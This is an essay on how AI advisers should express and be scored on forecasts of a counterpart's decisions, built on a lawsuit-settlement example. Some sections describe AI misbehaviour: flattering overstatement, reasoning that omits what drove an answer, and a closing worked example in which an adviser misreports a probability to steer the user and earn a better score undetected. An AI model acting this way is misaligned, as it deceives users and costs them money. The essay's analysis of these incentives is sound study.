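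Collins and Mandel also found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. In the settlement dispute, the user should ask for 200,000 even though the defendant is unlikely to accept it, but a user who is told only that acceptance is "unlikely" could take that as advice not to ask.

### Likelihood and confidence

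A forecast of 40% can rest on a lot of evidence or almost none. Suppose the user's law firm finds 500 disputes that match this one in every respect it can check, and the defendant accepted in 200 of them. Chance alone would rarely put that figure more than about four points from the true rate, so the forecast is safely above 32.5%. The defendant may still do something unexpected, perhaps because its board hasn't decided yet, but the user has no obvious question left to ask and should send the demand.

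If the firm instead finds five such disputes, and the defendant accepted in two of them, the base rate is also 40%. But two out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

A forecast can also be 40% because the assistant is missing one important fact. Suppose it doesn't know whether an insurer is paying for the defense, considers both answers equally likely, and would make these forecasts if it knew:

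| Who pays for the defense | Accepts 150,000 | Accepts 200,000 | Accepts 250,000 | Best demand (dollars) | Expected value (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer | 50% | 30% | 2% | 200,000 | 144,000 |
| The defendant | 70% | 50% | 38% | 250,000 | 169,400 |
| Not known | 60% | 40% | 20% | 200,000 | 152,000 |

If the user finds out before making a demand, the average expected value is (144,000 + 169,400) / 2 = 156,700 dollars, which is 4,700 more than demanding 200,000 without knowing. So the user's lawyer should ask, as long as asking costs less than 4,700 dollars. If the user has to make a demand today, 200,000 is the best choice whether the 40% comes from 500 cases or from ignorance.

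ICD 203 distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst may state both, but not in the same sentence, so that readers don't mistake "low confidence" for "low probability".

The rule has not worked well. Researchers at the National Intelligence University wrote in 2019 that agencies disagreed about how to assign confidence levels and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. They also pointed out that likelihood and confidence can't be fully independent, because the same factors affect both. An analyst with poor evidence shouldn't be almost certain, so it makes no sense to write "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and then express low confidence in the next sentence.

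An assistant can express doubt without a confidence label by saying how the forecast depends on an unknown fact. If it says "It's 30% if an insurer is paying and 50% if the defendant is," the plaintiff knows to find out who is paying, which they wouldn't learn from "I have moderate confidence in this."

### Guessing at facts

This works only if the assistant recognizes which facts it lacks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with factual questions in fields including law, business and health. The firm takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share that it answered wrongly instead of answering partially or admitting that it didn't know. It calls this share the hallucination rate.

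The rate varies widely among leading models. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a 59% rate means about 24 wrong answers among the other 40, and a 4% rate means one or two.

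The rates also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm removed the easiest questions in October, so these figures don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did.

A knowledgeable model's guesses may be harder to spot. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more of the questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so a user who checks a few of its facts will probably find them right and may stop checking. If it then invents an insurer for the defendant, that error lowers the forecast for 200,000 dollars to 30%.

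The test doesn't measure forecasting, where ignorance calls for a different response. An assistant that doesn't know who insures the defendant should say so. If it doesn't know whether the defendant will accept an offer, it can still give the base rate and explain that it has little else to go on.

### When the stated reasons aren't the real ones

Users want to know why the assistant says 40%, but a model's explanation may leave out some of what influenced its answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that a company had trained for forecasting. The model usually received five news articles with each question, wrote out its reasoning, and then gave an answer and the probability that the answer was right.

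The researchers removed one article at a time and compared the new probability and reasoning with the originals. In 460 cases, removing an article changed the probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have if the model had answered the same prompt again. Some of these 107 shifts may have been due to chance, since each probability was an average of only three answers. But across all 1,303 removals, how much the forecast changed was only weakly related to how much the reasoning changed.

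The model was more open about relying on false evidence. When the researchers added a misleading article, the model adopted the false claim and cited the article in 81% of questions. It adopted the claim without mentioning the article in only 2.5%. An assistant with the same habit would rely on a defendant's bluff, but it would tell the user that it had done so.

A larger model from the same family seemed to settle on most answers before it began reasoning. When the researchers made it answer immediately, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the test questions and stated nearly the same confidence. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points. Leading assistants may benefit more from reasoning, but the length of an explanation isn't evidence that the forecast is accurate. A long explanation may still persuade people, as presidents' justifications did in Blair and colleagues' experiments.

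The smaller model's stated probabilities were also unreliable. Its answers were right 70% of the time when the stated probability was 93%, and 44% of the time when it was 75%. The researchers trained a simple program to estimate from the model's internal activity how likely an answer was to be correct. Its estimates were off by about 4 points on average, compared with 9 for the model's stated probabilities. The internal activity apparently contained better information about the model's reliability than its stated probabilities did, but users of a commercial assistant can't access that information.

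The assistant should show its reasons, because the user can check whether they are true and relevant. But the user shouldn't treat them as a record of how the assistant reached the forecast. The user can test the explanation by removing a document, such as an angry email from the director, and asking again several times in new conversations. If the forecast changes but the original explanation never mentioned the email, that explanation is incomplete.

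A better solution is to have a program calculate the forecast from the written base rate and likelihood ratios, so that nothing else can influence the final step. Unstated influences can still affect the ratios, but the user can see the ratios and dispute them.

### A specimen answer

Suppose the user asks whether the defendant will accept 200,000 dollars. The file contains the law firm's records, the angry email and a letter in which the defendant's lawyer requests the user's invoices. Say that 60% of defendants who later accept make such a request, as do 50% of those who refuse. The assistant might answer:

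> They'll probably turn down $200,000, but I'd still ask for it. I put the chance that they agree in writing by June 30 at 60% for $150,000, 40% for $200,000 and 20% for $250,000. In your law firm's records, 80 of 200 defendants accepted a demand like the one for $200,000. The director's angry email slightly lowers the chance and their lawyer's request for your invoices slightly raises it, so I've stayed at 40%. The other two figures are rougher because the firm has fewer cases like them. The best reason to think they'll accept is that a trial would cost them about $240,000 on average, if they put your chance of winning at 45%, as I do. But they may think your case is weaker than that, or know something we don't. I also don't know who is paying for their defense. If it's an insurer, I'd lower the chance for $200,000 to 30%. If they're paying themselves, I'd raise it to 50% and ask for $250,000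 instead. Can your lawyer find out before you send the demand? If they refuse and you go to trial, there's a 55% chance that you'll lose and owe $60,000 in fees. If you couldn't afford that, you may want to ask for $150,000.

The user can check the adjustments. The odds start at 0.67, the email multiplies them by 0.83, and the request for invoices multiplies them by 1.2, which brings them back to 0.67. Without the email, the forecast would be 44% instead of 40%.

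Much of this follows ICD 203, which directs analysts to put the main message first, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and identify what would change their judgment. Analysts are also supposed to explain how a new judgment differs from an earlier one. For example, if the user reports the next day that an insurer is paying, the assistant should say that it has lowered the forecast from 40% to 30% for that reason.

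The answer is long for someone reading on a phone. The adviser could send only the first two sentences and the three percentages, and give the rest on request. It should still ask about the insurer, because the reply could change the recommendation.

### Flattery and evasion

A flattering assistant might say:

> You have a strong case, and they'd be foolish to risk a trial. They're very likely to accept $200,000.

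Suppose an adviser flatters the user by calling a 40% chance of getting 200,000 dollars "very likely", which means at least 80% under ICD 203. The defendant offers 180,000 before the user has made any demand, and the offer lapses if the user asks for more. If the user holds out and doesn't get 200,000, they will get 120,000. A user who believes the chance is 80% will hold out, because that seems worth 184,000 on average. At 40%, holding out is worth only 152,000, so the flattery costs the user 28,000 dollars on average. The offer is itself a reason to raise the 40% forecast, but holding out makes sense only if the chance is above 75%.

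An evasive assistant might say:

> It's hard to predict. They could accept, refuse or make a counter-offer, and a lot depends on how they see the evidence. You may want to discuss this with your lawyer.

All of this is true, but it doesn't help the user choose between $150,000 and $250,000. Even a hundred such cases couldn't show it to be wrong, though they could test a 40% forecast. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

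Sometimes the assistant can't estimate the odds. Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate, so that readers would plan for them. He also wanted analysts never to strengthen it with words like "serious". In the lawsuit, the assistant might say it is possible that the defendant will file for bankruptcy before trial, and that it has seen nothing about the company's finances. The user's lawyer can then look into them. The assistant shouldn't use "possible" for the settlement demand, because the firm's 200 past disputes are enough for an estimate.

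### When the user wants a yes or no

Some users will reply, "I don't want percentages. Will they accept, yes or no?" The assistant can answer directly without hiding the uncertainty:

> I don't expect them to, though about four in ten would. I'd still ask for $200,000, because you'd do better on average than by asking for less.

"No" alone would be a fair answer to the question, but it could lead the user to ask for too little. If the user really means "Should I ask for it?", the right answer is yes, even though that would be false as a forecast. An assistant that can't tell which question the user means should answer both.

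A flat yes or no is reasonable when the forecast is extreme. A plaintiff in one of the few cases that Lera and colleagues' model rated as nearly certain to fail may only need to hear "No, you'll almost certainly lose." When the defendant has a 40% chance of accepting, a user who asks for a yes or no is asking for more certainty than the evidence provides. The assistant can still be brief and choose a side, but it should include "four in ten", because a user who has heard only "no" may not be ready if the defendant accepts.

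## Scoring forecasts against what the other side did

When an assistant gives a 40% chance that the defendant will accept 200,000 dollars, the user can score the forecast as soon as the deadline passes. The user learns very little about the assistant from one score and more from an average over many disputes, as long as the assistant couldn't have improved that average by reporting something other than its real estimate.

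### Why honesty gets the best expected score

Suppose the adviser believes that the chance of acceptance is p and reports q. The score is (1 − q)² if the defendant accepts, which has probability p, and q² if it refuses. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The adviser's report has no effect on the second term, p(1 − p). The first term, (q − p)², is the average penalty for a dishonest report. It is zero if the adviser reports q = p and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected score. If the adviser believes 40% but reports 45%, the penalty is only 0.0025, so the Brier score does little to discourage small exaggerations.

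The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. It is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. The expected score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope in q is (q − p) / [q(1 − q)]. The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected score is again lowest at q = p.

The two rules differ most in how they score confident mistakes. The table shows the scores when the adviser expected the defendant to accept but the defendant refused.

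| Forecast of acceptance | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

Under the logarithmic rule, a single wrong forecast of 100% gets an infinitely bad score, so no later forecasts can repair the adviser's average. Metaculus, which compares forecasters using logarithmic scores, rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside a question's range, partly to avoid extremely bad scores.

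For a plaintiff choosing a demand, the Brier score is usually good enough, because a 1% chance of acceptance and a 0.1% chance lead to the same decision. A ministry asking whether a dispute could turn into a war needs to know whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%. If the war happens, the two forecasts get nearly the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.998) but clearly different logarithmic scores. However, using the logarithmic score would make the ministry's assessment of its adviser depend on a handful of rare events.

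Changing a score's scale can remove the incentive to be honest. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Someone who always answers 50% gets 50%, and someone with perfect foresight gets 100%. A reader pointed out that for a single forecast the index is no longer proper, meaning that an honest forecast may not get the best expected score. An adviser who believes an event has a 40% chance can expect an index of 52% by saying so and 60% by saying 0%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which published the index, acknowledged the error but added that its rankings are unaffected, because converting average Brier scores to the index leaves the forecasters in the same order.

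### Splitting the score into three parts

An adviser can get a poor Brier score because its probabilities are too high or too low, because it can't tell likely cases from unlikely ones, or because the questions were hard. A standard formula, usually attributed to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, separates these:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Resolution measures how far the outcomes differ between the cases the adviser called likely and those it called unlikely. Here are ten invented forecasts.

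| Counterpart's decision | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays the full claim | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Landlord lowers the rent | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Competitor drops its patent suit | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| Ministry lifts an import ban | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Defendant accepts 250,000 dollars | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Supplier cuts its price by 8% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
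| Buyer signs for two years | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Bank extends the loan | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| Government files a trade complaint | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Union accepts the pay offer | 80% | No | 0.64 |

The average squared error is 0.22. Four of the ten events happened, so the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. One of the five events with a 20% forecast happened, which matches the forecast, but only three of the five with an 80% forecast did. The calibration error is therefore ½ × 0² + ½ × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.02. The two groups' frequencies, 20% and 60%, each differ from the overall 40% by 20 points, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty equals the average squared error, 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

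This adviser can tell likely decisions from unlikely ones, but its 80% forecasts seem overconfident. However, even if the adviser were perfectly calibrated, three or fewer of five such forecasts would come true about 26% of the time.

The table also mixes forecasts about landlords, unions and governments. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that these formulas generally suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. The wording of a question can also change the calibration error. If the last question had asked whether the union would reject the offer, the same belief would have been a 20% forecast of something that happened. The Brier score would still be 0.22, but the calibration error would fall from 0.02 to about 0.012. A law firm can avoid both problems by scoring only forecasts about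 settlement demands and always wording the question the same way.

Good calibration overall can also hide errors in one field. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. An assistant could likewise look calibrated while overestimating plaintiffs' chances and underestimating defendants', because the two errors cancel.

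### Comparing the adviser with a baseline

A Brier score means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) notes that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise impresses nobody. A score of 0.10 would be excellent for settlement demands that succeed 40% of the time, but poor for lawsuits that plaintiffs lose 95% of the time. An adviser would score about 0.05 on those lawsuits by always forecasting a 95% chance that the plaintiff loses.

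The usual solution is to calculate how much of a baseline forecaster's error the adviser removes:

skill = 1 − (adviser's Brier score / baseline's Brier score).

A baseline that always forecasts the 40% acceptance rate scores 0.24. An adviser that says 40% in every dispute has no calibration error and no resolution, so it also scores 0.24 and has zero skill. It adds nothing for a law firm that already has the records, but it would help a user who would otherwise have assumed 60%, which scores 0.28 on average. The fairest baseline is therefore whatever the user would rely on without the adviser, which may be the firm's records or the lawyer's own estimate.

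A small improvement in score can be worth a lot of money. In the earlier example, the chance that the defendant accepts 200,000 dollars is 30% if an insurer is paying for the defense and 50% if the defendant is paying. An adviser who finds out which is true in every case scores 0.23 on average for that demand, only 0.01 better than one who always forecasts the base rate. Yet the same information, applied to all three possible demands, was worth 4,700 dollars per case.

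### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose an adviser says 60% in 100 separate disputes and is right to do so. On average, 60 of the counterparts will do what it forecast, but the number will vary by luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. Anything from 50 to 70 would be unsurprising. If the true rate were 55%, these 100 disputes would probably not reveal it. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, so a firm would need about 400 forecasts of 60% to get it down to 2.5 points. At 20 disputes a year that would take two decades, and by then the firm would have replaced the model many times.

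Comparing two forecasters on the same disputes helps because luck affects both. Even so, the 0.01 advantage of knowing who pays for the defense would need about 370 disputes to reach twice its standard error. An adviser who could sort defendants into equal groups with a 20% and a 60% chance of accepting would score 0.20, and about 80 disputes would be enough to show that much larger advantage. So a firm with 200 closed files can tell whether an adviser is much better than the firm's own records, but not whether the adviser is slightly better.

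These figures assume the disputes are independent. If 30 of them involve the same insurer and it changes its settlement policy, they behave more like one case than 30. Metaculus gives some questions less weight for this reason.

The adviser also has to leave its recorded forecasts unchanged. WorldMonitor, which publishes AI forecasts of geopolitical events along with their scores, promised to keep the forecasts' original probabilities. In October 2026 it disclosed that an audit had found some forecasts scored on a later probability than the one first published, and others counted twice. Later probabilities tend to be more accurate because more is known by then. A firm should therefore save each forecast with its date and score that version.

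### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

AI forecasters now do about as well as the best human forecasters on public questions. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and conflict statistics. The rest are "market questions" from prediction platforms. ForecastBench compares the AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

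In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, which has several models research a question and another combine their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

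The institute gave several caveats. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to compare them with AI forecasts on different questions, using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Results may change as more questions resolve, and the margins of error overlap so much that the data fit parity better than an AI lead. Finding no difference also doesn't show that there is none, especially when only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved.

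Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters answered once, mostly alone and with little chance to update, although research shows that they do better in teams. It also argued there that many market questions are too easy to answer from data, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls such questions "dataset questions in market clothing" and contrasts them with what the company's clients ask about, such as new geopolitical situations with little data.

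This objection matters for forecasts of counterparts, who may try to mislead the forecaster and whose decisions may lack the hundreds of comparable cases found in a sports record or a temperature series. But it shows only that ForecastBench has tested the harder questions less, not that people would do better on them.

Metaculus makes a fairer comparison, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions at about the same time. In early 2026, ten professional forecasters, who could see and discuss each other's forecasts, competed against a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points, which is about the difference between giving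 the actual outcome a 50.6% chance and giving it 50%. A year earlier they had won by 20 points, which is about the difference between 61% and 50%.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap then shrank to 0.26 points. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals lead by a large margin, but these results don't support that claim. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, though individual rankings depend more on luck.

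People on both sides of this debate have commercial interests. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that AI forecasters are now close to the best humans, which he had denied a year earlier, but he works with an AI forecasting company. The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which would settle the complaint about old data, but it had published no results from that round by early December.

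### The market price as a baseline

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. If that price implies a 36% chance, a model can get a respectable score by answering 36%. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, therefore used the market price on the day the forecasts were due as the baseline. That price was slightly more accurate than the one forecasters saw. By August 2026, 442 of 527 entries had done significantly worse than the price, and none had done significantly better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Without that correction, two entries appeared to beat the price: Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entries whose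 results were compatible with matching the market.

Dominus argues that these two deserve some credit anyway, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out for its high score on the same leaderboard. Both may have a small real advantage, but the evidence is weak.

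The superforecasters' published index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts date from 2024. The index fell because it depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, and the pool had become harder. Their Brier score remained 0.017 better than the market's on the questions they answered. The difference from a baseline is more useful to publish than the index, because it doesn't change when other questions join the pool.

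Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 rate cut, when they kept their forecast at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. Their Brier score for that meeting was better than the market's by less than 0.01, and the logarithmic rule would have given them an infinite penalty if they had been wrong.

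### Disputes with no market price

Nobody runs a market on whether a particular defendant will accept 200,000 dollars, so an assistant has no price to copy or improve on. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the market price, little better than answering 50% every time. When given the price, they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by repeating it. These models lack the research tools of the best entries, so the result probably understates what a good system can do. The Metaculus results are more encouraging, since the bots there came close to professionals whose forecasts they couldn't see. But those questions were about public matters such as Tesla's deliveries, where a bot can search for news.

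Public questions are also often nearly settled. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%. A plaintiff usually wants help with a decision that could go either way, and a good average score on nearly settled questions is little evidence of skill at forecasting such decisions.

The adviser's forecasts are also conditional on the user's move. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. A new test is under way. Until its results appear, a high rank on ForecastBench is weak evidence that an assistant can predict how much a defendant's answer would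 change if the user demanded $250,000 instead of $150,000.

A company that runs an assistant with millions of users could in principle collect thousands of private outcomes, but it would depend on users to report them. Suppose it forecasts a 40% chance of acceptance in 100 cases, and the forecasts are accurate, so 40 defendants accept and 60 refuse. If 80% of the users who got a deal report back but only 40% of the others do, the company learns of 32 acceptances and 24 refusals. The acceptance rate would then appear to be 57%, and raising the forecasts to match would make them less accurate.

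A law firm is more likely to keep a complete record, because it learns how all its cases end. It can have the assistant forecast each new dispute, ask the responsible lawyer for a separate estimate before showing them the assistant's, and compare both with the 40% base rate. After a few years, the record would be better evidence about that firm's disputes than any public ranking, though it could reveal only large differences.

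### Diplomacy

Governments have even less evidence. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 research papers and found 12 that directly tested AI on foreign policy or a close substitute. Five covered real foreign-policy problems, such as the risk that models escalate a crisis, and seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The true number is probably higher, because they screened mainly titles and abstracts and governments may have run secret tests, though secret tests don't help an outsider judge a commercial assistant.

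They attribute the gap partly to features of foreign policy. Governments conceal what they want, so researchers may not learn it even after a government has acted. Officials dispute what happened and pursue several aims at once, so there is no single measure of success. Nobody can observe how the other side would have responded to a different policy.

These difficulties are less serious for forecasts of specific acts. If a trade ministry asks whether another government will file a formal complaint within 60 days, the public record will show the answer. It won't show whether the tariff was wise or whether the other government has become less willing to cooperate on something else. If the ministry scores only the forecasts that are easy to verify, it could end up with an adviser that is well calibrated on formal filings but hasn't been tested on what the minister most wants to know.

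Pozniak and Sania propose testing one task at a time. For example, a test of whether a system can spot signs of escalation would measure its calibration and count its false alarms, while a test of its policy options would check whether the options cover the trade-offs and are legal. Testers should specify in advance what they can score directly, what experts have to judge and what must remain unresolved. Pozniak and Sania also recommend comparing officials working alone, the model working alone and the two together. A ministry has no market price to compare forecasts against, so its experienced staff are the right baseline.

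The ministry would still have few cases. If it had forecast all 49 of the American tariff threats and investigations counted earlier, and given each a 25% chance, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points even if the cases were independent, which they weren't, because one president made the decisions. Pooling records with allied governments would add cases, but Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries using the same model may all make the same mistake. If ten ministries asked one model about the same threat, their ten entries would amount to only one test of the model.

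## Scoring forecasts that the user acted on

A law firm that records every forecast and outcome still can't check most of its adviser's forecasts. In the settlement example, the adviser gives the chance that the defendant would accept each of three demands. The user makes only one of them, so nobody learns how the defendant would have answered the other two. The user also chooses the demand after reading the forecasts, so the adviser influences which forecasts the firm can test.

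The 45% chance of winning at trial has a similar problem, because a case that settles never shows what the court would have decided.

### Cases that settle

Suppose 100 plaintiffs each have a 45% chance of winning, as far as anyone on their side can tell, and each demands 200,000 dollars. Forty defendants accept. If the sixty who refuse tend to have stronger cases, as in Bebchuk's model, the plaintiffs might win only 24 of those trials, or 40%. The forecast of 45% would still be right, because the forty plaintiffs who settled would have won 21 of their trials, making 45 wins in all. But the firm would see only the 40% and conclude that its adviser is too optimistic.

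If the firm corrected this supposed error, it would hurt its later clients. At 40%, the fallback appears to be worth 100,000 dollars instead of 120,000, so the firm would tell a client to accept a 110,000-dollar offer that the client should refuse.

There is no standard correction for this. Lera and colleagues summarize a 1984 model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, in which a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by more than the savings from settling. In the settlement example, that limit was 30 percentage points. Gaps that large occur most often in close cases, so the cases that courts decide are an unusually uncertain sample. Later studies confirmed that tried cases differ from settled ones but did not find that plaintiffs win a uniform 50% of trials. Theorists have since qualified what anyone can infer from win rates.

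The firm can do better by asking for two forecasts, one of the chance of winning as things stand and one of the chance of winning if the defendant refuses to settle for 200,000. It can check the second forecast against verdicts, but checking the first would require someone to try cases that would otherwise have settled.

American courts do something close to this in mass litigation. When thousands of people sue over the same drug or device, a single judge often handles the early stages of all the cases and may order a few "bellwether" trials to show what the rest are worth. *Estimating the Impact of Case Management in MDLs* (Helland and Yun, 2025) found that this process increased the number of resolved cases by 13% to 25%. The parties may have learned something from the verdicts, although these judges also press them in other ways to settle. Bellwether cases are an imperfect sample because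 the judge can generally try only cases from their own district unless the parties agree otherwise, and either side can settle a case it expects to lose.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can affect the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a forecast self-fulfilling if it causes itself to be correct and self-defeating if it causes itself to be incorrect. Suppose an assistant tells a plaintiff that settlement talks will almost certainly fail, so the plaintiff stops returning the other lawyer's calls and the talks fail. This self-fulfilling forecast gets an excellent score. Another assistant warns that the defendant will probably let the deadline pass without responding, so the plaintiff's lawyer phones the day before and gets an answer. This self-defeating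 forecast gets a bad score, even though it was more useful.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecaster can sometimes account for the reaction. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a forecaster can do so whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, without sudden jumps.

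For example, suppose the user's lawyer works harder for a settlement when one seems likely, so that the chance of settling is 20% plus half of whatever chance the adviser forecasts. The only correct forecast is then 40%, because it is the only one that equals the chance it produces.

But the adviser gets a better expected score by calling a settlement impossible than by reporting 40%. If it reports q and the resulting chance is p, its expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). With p = 0.2 + 0.5q, this simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1q, which is lowest, and therefore best, at q = 0. Reporting 0% instead of 40% lowers the expected score from 0.24 to 0.20, but also lowers the chance of settling from 40% to 20%.

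Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never the correct one, and in their simulations errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. There can also be several correct forecasts. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank.

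### When no forecast is correct

Boeken and colleagues define a correct forecast F by the equation

F = P(Y | do(F)),

where the right-hand side is the probability of the outcome Y when the forecaster announces F. Sometimes no number satisfies it. Their example is an epidemic, but a tariff works the same way. Suppose a trade ministry will impose a tariff only if its adviser puts the chance of retaliation at 50% or less, and the other government will retaliate if there is a tariff and not otherwise. If the adviser says 30%, the ministry goes ahead and the other government retaliates. If the adviser says 80%, the ministry holds back and nothing happens. Every possible forecast is wrong.

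Perdomo shows that a forecaster can still be calibrated over many such cases by choosing its forecasts partly at random. The ministry's adviser could switch at random between 50% and 50.1%. The other government would retaliate after the first and not after the second, so it would retaliate about half the time, as forecast, but the forecasts would be useless to the ministry. Perdomo proves that forecasts made this way can pass very demanding calibration tests and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

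The better solution is to give a separate forecast for each move the user could make. "They'll retaliate if you impose the tariff, and they won't if you don't" is correct whatever the ministry does next. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditioning on the user's action guarantees that a correct forecast exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through that action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. If we know only what influences what, and not how, no weaker conditions guarantee this.

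The three forecasts in the settlement example already have this form, but they may not meet the condition. A user who has read "40%" may write a more timid letter than one who has read "60%", or may show the forecast to the defendant. The adviser can reduce the problem by describing the move more exactly, including the wording of the letter and the date. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what they would order, so the forecast could still influence the choice of dish.

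### How an adviser gains by steering the user

Even if a correct forecast exists for every demand, the Brier score may not reward the adviser for reporting it. The adviser cannot affect the term p(1 − p) in an ordinary forecast, but here it can, because its report helps decide which event the firm will score.

| Demand (dollars) | True chance of acceptance | Expected Brier score if the user makes this demand | Value to the user on honest forecasts (dollars) | Apparent value if the adviser says 10% for 200,000 (dollars) |
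|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 60% | 0.24 | 138,000 | 138,000 |
| 200,000 | 40% | 0.24 | 152,000 | 128,000 |
| 250,000 | 20% | 0.16 | 146,000 | 146,000 |

If the adviser honestly reports a 40% chance that the other side will accept a demand for 200,000 dollars, the user makes that demand and the adviser expects a score of 0.24. If it reports 10% instead, the user demands 250,000 dollars. The adviser honestly forecasts a 20% chance of acceptance for that demand, and it expects a better score of 0.16 because a refusal is easier to predict. A report of 32% for the first demand would have been enough to make the user switch. The switch loses the user 6,000 dollars on average, and nobody discovers the lie because the user never makes the demand it was about.

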